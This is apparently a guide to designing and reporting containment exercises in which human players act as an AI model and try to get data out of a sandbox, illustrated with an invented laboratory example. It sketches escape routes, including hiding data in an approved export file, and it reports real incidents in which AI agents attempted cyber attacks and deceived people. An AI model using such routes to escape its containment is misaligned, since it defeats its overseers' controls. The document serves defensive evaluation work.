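Good–Turing needs at least one escape. If there are none, the host can still put an upper bound on how often similar players would succeed. If each player independently has a chance p of escaping, the chance that ten players all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 26 per cent, so after ten failures the 95 per cent upper bound on a similar player's success rate is about 26 per cent.

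If none of ten players escapes, the upper bound on the true escape rate is still 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That is weak assurance from an exercise that few organisations could afford. At a true rate of 26 per cent, another ten players would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one escape. Lowering the bound to 5 per cent takes 59 players without an escape, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes 299. With a single player, as at the imagined company, the bound is 95 per cent.

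The same calculation gives a lower bound when every run succeeds. In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95 per cent lower bound of about 78 per cent on its success rate.

The bound applies only to similar players, meaning those with the same skill, briefing, permissions and hours, and not to a more capable model. It also assumes that the ten players are independent. If they trained at the same firm and try the same things, their ten failures may be only as informative as three independent ones, which would give an upper bound of 63 per cent.

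When nobody escapes, a host can still learn more from the exercise by looking at how far each player got. The bound is the same whether ten players never passed the first layer or all ten stalled one step from the outside server, though any engineer would worry more about the second group.

### Leg-ups and the EU's twelve weeks

If players keep stalling at the same layer, the layers behind it remain untested. On the three-step route with a mean of 20 hours per step, for example, the player never starts the last step in 41 per cent of 40-hour exercises.

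A leg-up gives a stuck player some information or access so that later stages are still tested. If the referee provides the missing access whenever the player has spent 13 hours on one step, the player always reaches the last step with at least 14 hours left. A leg-up gives the player something real, such as a design document or a working account on the next machine, whereas a white card declares that a step has succeeded.

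The EU has made leg-ups part of a formal testing scheme for the financial sector. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, certain banks, insurers and other financial firms must undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to threaten the firm and work against its live systems. This evidence comes from security tests of attackers breaking in, rather than an AI breaking out. The European Commission's 2025 technical standards require the active phase to last at least 12 weeks. They also allow leg-ups for testers who cannot advance on their own, given by a small control team at the firm that knows about the test while the defenders do not.

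Twelve weeks is much longer than most security tests. It gives testers time to work slowly and avoid attention, as a patient intruder would. One tester working full time would have 480 hours and, under the simple model, about a 70 per cent chance of finding a 400-hour route. Even this scheme allows for testers getting stuck for lack of time, which suggests that a host with one week should plan its leg-ups from the start.

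The rules should say when a player qualifies for help, and the referee should start with the smallest help that might work. A hint about where to look preserves more of the test than a password does. Each time a player gets help, the log should include the time, what the player received, and what the player would have tried next without it.

The result must record assisted and unassisted steps separately. As with an exercise that starts partway along the route, an escape with help does not prove the whole route until somebody completes the assisted step unaided. A player who knows that help arrives after 13 hours might stop trying after ten, so it is better to pay players for their time than for their progress, and to let only the referee know exactly when help will arrive.

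### What must halt play

A stopping rule ends the search when the host has learned enough or run out of budget, whereas a halt condition applies regardless of how the search is going. Mixing the two is dangerous because, if an accident ends the exercise, a player close to an escape has a reason not to report the accident.

The halt conditions should cover more than the test systems, because in AISI's July 2026 incident agents tried to deceive real people. Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* reports that the first sign of trouble was unusual data leaving the research systems, which the security team noticed on 28 July.

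Play should halt when any of these happens:

- Traffic reaches a system that is not on the permitted list, or data leaves the containment in a way the referee cannot explain.
- A person outside the exercise receives a message, a file or a request from the player.
- A service that other people depend on slows down or fails.
- The player comes across real personal data, or a real secret that the rules do not cover.
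- A tool copies itself, or continues to act after the player has told it to stop.
- Somebody finds signs of a real intruder.
- The logs stop, or the referee loses contact with the player.
- Police, guards or a landlord respond to what they think is a crime.
- Anyone taking part is in danger or in serious distress.
- The environment turns out to differ from its description, including when the player reports that the task looks impossible.

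The intended escape, in which data reaches the company's own outside server, needs an exception. The referee should list that server as permitted and treat data sent anywhere else as a reason to halt.

Anyone should be able to stop the exercise, including the player, the operator and a technician who knows only a phone number to call. The EU's standards similarly let the head of the control team suspend a test that risks damaging data or disrupting important services. Only the referee should be able to restart play, and only after the owner of any affected system agrees. The referee also needs a switch that cuts the player's connection, and should test it before play because such a switch can fail, as OpenAI's automatic stop did in September 2026.

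A halt has to cause little trouble, or people will let play continue, as OpenAI's staff did after the alert in June 2026. It helps if the rules say that nobody will be blamed for a halt that turns out to be unnecessary.

### Whether to restore lost time

On the last day of the imagined company's exercise, the referee stopped play for two hours because a machine had slowed down. Play still ended at six, so the player had 22 hours instead of 24. This lowers the chance of finding a route with a τ of 40 hours from 45 to 42 per cent. One such halt makes little difference, but five would lower the chance to 30 per cent, and the company would still report the length as "three days".

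By default, all time lost to halts should be restored, so that the host can't shorten the search by calling them and the player has no reason to hide a problem. This should apply even if the player caused the halt by accident, since the exercise tests the containment rather than the player's conduct. But a deliberate breach of the rules should end that player's participation. The player should not keep working on the problem during a halt, because thinking is part of the search.

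An interruption that is part of the containment does not count as a halt. If a monitor detects the player and cuts the connection, as it would cut off the model, the defence has worked. The referee should record the detection as a result and not add back the lost time. The player can then continue from the same position as if nobody had noticed, and the referee should mark that part of the exercise separately in the log.

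If play cannot resume, the result is "incomplete", not "no escape". Mathur reports that AISI treated a run this way when an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs, and gave the model's record as 11 out of 11 completed runs. Leaving out a run is fair when the interruption had nothing to do with the attack. But leaving out runs in which the player's own attempts crashed the environment would remove those where the player was doing something unusual, so the referee should report them separately with the cause of the crash.

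## Writing the rules and reporting the result: a worked example

Before play, the host records decisions about disclosure, staff, hidden channels, property and time in one short document. These decisions limit what the host can conclude afterwards. The exercise below is invented, including the laboratory, players and result.

A laboratory plans to train a model for four weeks in an offline research sandbox. Before the run, it hires six outside security researchers to play the model for 40 hours each. Three are informed players and three are blind. The referee assigns them by lot, because a host that chose the groups itself might brief the people it thought strongest. All six play in the same week, each on a separate copy of the sandbox and its supporting services, so that one player's attempts don't disturb another's.

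### The rules page

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a person with the model's access get data out of sandbox build 14 within 40 hours? The research director will use the answer to decide whether the four-week run starts. |
| Starting position | The model's account, tools, processors and network connections. Players may not carry data out through their own screens or laptops. |
| Escape condition | A random 256-bit string, different for each player, arrives on the referee's server outside the network perimeter. |
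| Disclosure | Informed players get the design, code, configuration, alert thresholds and earlier test reports, without passwords. Blind players get this page and whatever the account reveals. |
| Allowed channels | Every program and network service that the player can reach from the sandbox |
| Simulated channels | Requests to staff, by white card. Hardware swaps, with the referee's assistant as the technician. |
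| Excluded channels | Covert channels, suppliers' own servers, and anything that could injure someone |
| Time | 40 working hours over five days. After an escape, the referee forbids that route to that player, who then continues. The referee restores time lost to halts. |
| Halts | Unexplained outgoing traffic, contact with an outsider, harm to a shared service, loss of logs, or a request from anyone taking part |
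| Referee | Two people from another firm, who report to the laboratory's board. They settle disputes in writing on the same day, and only they can restart play. |
| Report | The referee writes it. The laboratory may correct facts and remove details of how a route works, but may not change the conclusion. |

The page names no service, because the blind players read it too. It also names the person who will act on the answer. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends this because an exercise without such a person can produce a compelling report that nobody has to act on.

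The last row matters because a host that can edit the conclusion can undo every other rule. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes similar terms for outside evaluators of AI developers. The developer has a limited time to point out factual errors and a narrow right to redact. The evaluators keep editorial control and can state whether the redactions affect their conclusions.

### The result and the disputed move

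| Player | Briefing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Informed | Escapes through the logging service in hour 19 and the package store in hour 35 |
| 2 | Informed | Escapes through the export of results in hour 26, with a white card |
| 3 | Informed | Gets past the innermost layer but sends nothing out |
| 4 | Blind | Is still mapping the network when time runs out |
| 5 | Blind | Finds the logging service in hour 36 but has no time to use it |
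| 6 | Blind | Is still mapping the network when time runs out |

The dispute concerns player 2, who hides the string in a file of results and asks the on-call engineer to approve it for export. The team that built the sandbox objects that no engineer would approve a file without reading it. The referee looks up the engineers' written instructions, which require them to check only the size and format. The model could have sent the same request, so the referee grants a white card for the approval. The card does not cover the automatic filter between the file and the outside, so player 2 has to actually get past it, and succeeds.

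The sandbox team may still be right about its engineers. The ruling allowed the exercise to reach the filter, which turned out to have a fault, but the ruling is not evidence that anyone would have approved the file.

### The conclusion that the result supports

The referee could write:

> Build 14 failed to contain a person who had the model's access and the design documents. Within 40 hours, one of three informed players got data out unaided, by two routes. A second informed player got data out by a route that needs an engineer's approval, which the referee assumed would be given. None of three blind players escaped, but that is weak evidence about a model that will run for four weeks. Nobody tested covert channels or suppliers' servers. The run should not start on this build.

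The first sentence can be definite because a single unaided escape proves that a route exists. The wording about player 2 is more careful than "two of three informed players escaped", which is true under the rules, but anyone who read only that summary wouldn't know about the assumed approval.

The three blind players' failures are weak evidence that the sandbox is safe as long as the model never sees the design, though a manager who wants the run to start might prefer that conclusion. Three failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63 per cent among similar blind players. Player 5 had also found the service that player 1 escaped through, and ran out of time four hours later. The model will have 672 hours, almost 17 times as long as each player had.

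The sandbox may still have other escape routes a month later, when the same manager might argue that **the laboratory has repaired all three routes, so the sandbox now holds**. The players found those three in 240 hours, but only one player found the export route and only one found the package store, which suggests that there were more to find. Player 1 found the package store only because the referee had forbidden the logging service. The repairs also create a new build, build 15, that nobody has attacked. The laboratory could ask players 1 and 2 to retry their routes for a day, and then give a new informed player a full week.

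### What three players per group can show

The difference between the groups could easily be luck. Two of the six players escaped, both from the informed group. If the briefing had made no difference, both would still have been in that group in 3 of the 15 possible pairings, or 20 per cent of the time. Even a split of three escapes to none would happen by chance one time in 20. The 95 per cent confidence interval for an informed player's success rate runs from about 9 to 99 per cent.

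*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 automated attacks, recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of attacker and target. At $1,000 a day per person for five days, two groups of 30 people would cost $300,000, compared with $30,000 for the laboratory's six players. The laboratory should therefore base its decision on the routes the players found, which exist however few people played, and treat the comparison between groups as tentative evidence.

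The study also recommends that logs separate an attacker's own failures from faults in the service it runs on. Its first draft had mixed the two, so the researchers had to reclassify their runs. With three players per group, one such mistake would change a third of a group's results.

### The same week under different rules

The table assumes that everyone makes the same moves as before, as far as the new rules allow.

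| Rules | Players who escape | Routes in the report |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 1 and 2 | Logging, export, package store |
| Staff excluded | 1 | Logging, package store |
| Each player stops after one escape | 1 and 2 | Logging, export |
| All play ends at the first escape | 1 | Logging |
| Staff excluded, and all play ends at the first escape | 1 | Logging |
| Blind players only | None | None |

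The sandbox is identical in every row. If the laboratory excludes staff, it loses evidence about its engineers and also misses the software fault in the filter, because the filter comes after the approval and no player reaches it. However, Player 2 would have more time for other routes and might find one that the table leaves out.

If all play ends at the first escape, the laboratory learns about the logging service on Wednesday morning and saves more than half the playing time. But if it then repairs that service and starts the run, the package store is still open, and the model can use it without help. The blind players have also had only 19 hours, so the comparison between groups means even less than before.

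### Carrying the gaps into the conclusion

Readers of the report need to know what the rules left out, whether anything else covers it, and how the omission limits the conclusion. The laboratory's table could look like this.

| Left out or assumed | Evidence that covers the gap | Wording for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's approval (simulated) | The instructions permit it, but nobody has tested the engineers | One escape depends on an assumed approval |
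| A technician's help (simulated) | The assistant, following the real work instructions, refused the only request | Weak evidence that this channel is closed |
| Covert channels (excluded) | None | Untested, so copies of the model may be able to coordinate |
| Suppliers' servers (excluded) | A supplier's own test report, two years old | The laboratory relies on the supplier's word |
| Acts that could injure someone (excluded) | An inspection found no machinery that the model can control | Outside the model's reach at present |
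| Searches longer or faster than a person's week | A weekend of automated search by an older AI model found nothing new | Slower or harder routes may exist |
| The live sandbox (the players used copies) | The referee compared the settings on the first morning and found no differences | The result applies to build 14 on that date |

"None" is an acceptable entry and, when true, is more useful than a weak document cited to fill the space. METR and Redwood Research set a good example in October 2026 when, The Straits Times reports, they said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

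The last column should also state when the conclusion expires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that audit findings carry explicit assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. The laboratory would then need a new exercise, or at least a review, whenever the model gets another tool or the run becomes longer.

A single score cannot replace the table. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes adding up the hours that experts spend testing a model, with each tester's hours multiplied by one weight for independence and another for access. The access weight is 1.0 for testers who can see the model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only send it queries. If the laboratory used these weights for its informed and blind players and treated all six as fully independent, its 240 hours would become 120 × 1.0 + 120 × 0.2 = 144.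 The proposal calls its access weights illustrative, and they concern access to a model, not to a containment. A weighted total would make it harder to advertise hours that players spent drawing maps, but it would not show that covert channels got no hours.

### Whether published reports include this information

Too few hosts have published reports on their escape exercises for anyone to compare them. The closest evidence comes from red-teaming of AI models, where testers mostly try to make a model produce harmful output.

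*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six public cases of red-teaming, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Testers found problems in all six, but no developer decided against releasing its model. Only three cases came with specific examples of the harmful behaviour, and one of those came with the full set of 38,961 attacks. None came with complete cost figures. The researchers found the cases through public reports and news stories, so they may not be typical.

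Feffer and colleagues ask every report to cover at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the organisation did about the findings, and any other evaluations of the same system. They also want organisations to name significant risks that they knowingly left untested. They warn that without such details, red-teaming could become "an approval-stamping process". The laboratory's table covers the untested risks, but its report should also give the $30,000 in players' fees, the cost of the referee and the state of each repair.

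Reports on AI models became more detailed in 2025 and 2026, though the later studies measure different things from the 2024 survey. According to VentureBeat's *anthropic vs openai red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, the safety document for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is 153 pages long and the one for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 60. Their methods differ, so buyers have trouble comparing the two documents.

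*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against a published reporting standard with 23 criteria. At least one of the three developers met each of 16 criteria at least partly. No developer met the other seven, which include stating what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, and the check covered written tests of chemical and biological knowledge, not red-teaming.

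When a developer withheld details, citing their sensitivity, Reed and colleagues still counted them as reported under the standard if a third party had vouched for them. In a containment exercise, a host that cannot safely publish an escape route could similarly have an outsider confirm that the route existed and that the repair works.

Other evidence from this period is less encouraging. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that most system cards, the documents developers publish about their AI systems, concentrate on the model and leave out the controls around it, such as isolation and logging. An escape exercise tests those controls. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (March 2026) still described many red-team campaigns as run in private and ending in terse summaries.

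Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that some reports do not describe the testers' instructions. They call results without the instructions "uninterpretable". They also had an AI model carry out 22,500 attacks on five other models under 45 versions of the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples, and less often when they spelled out a definition of the harm. These attacks were attempts to elicit harmful text, so examples and definitions may not have the same effects in escape exercises. But if wording affects results there too, a host could change its escape rate without excluding anything. The host should publish the rules page word for word and give every player in a group the same one.

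OpenAI's October 2026 account of its containment tests is unusually informative for a developer, but the social media summary, as reproduced by ETV Bharat, omits the agents' limited internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that access in the full post, according to Business Standard. Many people will read only the summary, so it should include the gaps and partial escapes too.

Reporting has increased and become more detailed in some areas, but it remains weak on test conditions and the controls around the model, which matter most in an escape exercise.

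### Signs that a host wanted a pass

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) claims that developers design internal evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, and not to find as many failures as possible. That is an argument from incentives, and outsiders can rarely establish what a particular host intended. They can look at what it did:

- The host narrows the scope after a finding. In the invented exercise, the sandbox team might ask on Wednesday afternoon to exclude the logging service because another department runs it.
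- The referee reports to the people who built or run the defences.
- The exclusions match weaknesses that the host already knew about from earlier tests.
- The host redefines escape once data has arrived, for example by adding that the amount must be "significant".
- Play is shorter than the time in which earlier players escaped.
- The host does not invite back a player who succeeded last time.
- Extra staff watch the alarms during play but will not be there during the model's run.
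- The host ran several exercises and reported one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for evaluation reports, asks about unreported runs and earlier versions for this reason.

Any of these can have an innocent explanation. For example, the logging service might belong to a supplier who never agreed to the test. The referee should then ask to see the contract, exclude the service from that moment, and still report Wednesday morning's escape. It helps to keep every dated draft of the rules in storage that nobody can alter. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends this kind of storage for records of what its agents do.

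Using outside players reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues argue that external teams may recommend blocking a release, which internal teams may never do, but often lack the power to block it. For auditors of AI companies, Brundage and colleagues want public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard terms that keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A host could adopt disclosure immediately by stating in its report who chose and paid the players and the referee.

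### Good reasons for a narrow scope

Hosts also have good reasons to leave things out. Some exclusions protect people or other organisations' property, and others save money. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that a longer evaluation gives more confidence in the results but takes more supervision by the company and can delay a release. A laboratory may limit an exercise because it cannot spare an engineer to supervise six players for a month, rather than to hide something.

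A narrow scope can produce a better search. In the 2024 survey, some testers with broad instructions and little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Players told only to get out of a sandbox may likewise spend the week on the service they know best. If the laboratory is worried about the export filter, it might learn more from two days of play restricted to that filter than from another week of unrestricted play.

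The host has to narrow its claim to match the exercise. After two days on the filter, the laboratory can report that a player with the design did not get past the repaired filter in 16 hours, but not that build 15 passed. An exclusion leaves the same gap whatever the reason for it. If the laboratory skipped covert channels only because specialists were too expensive, the entry in its table is still "None".
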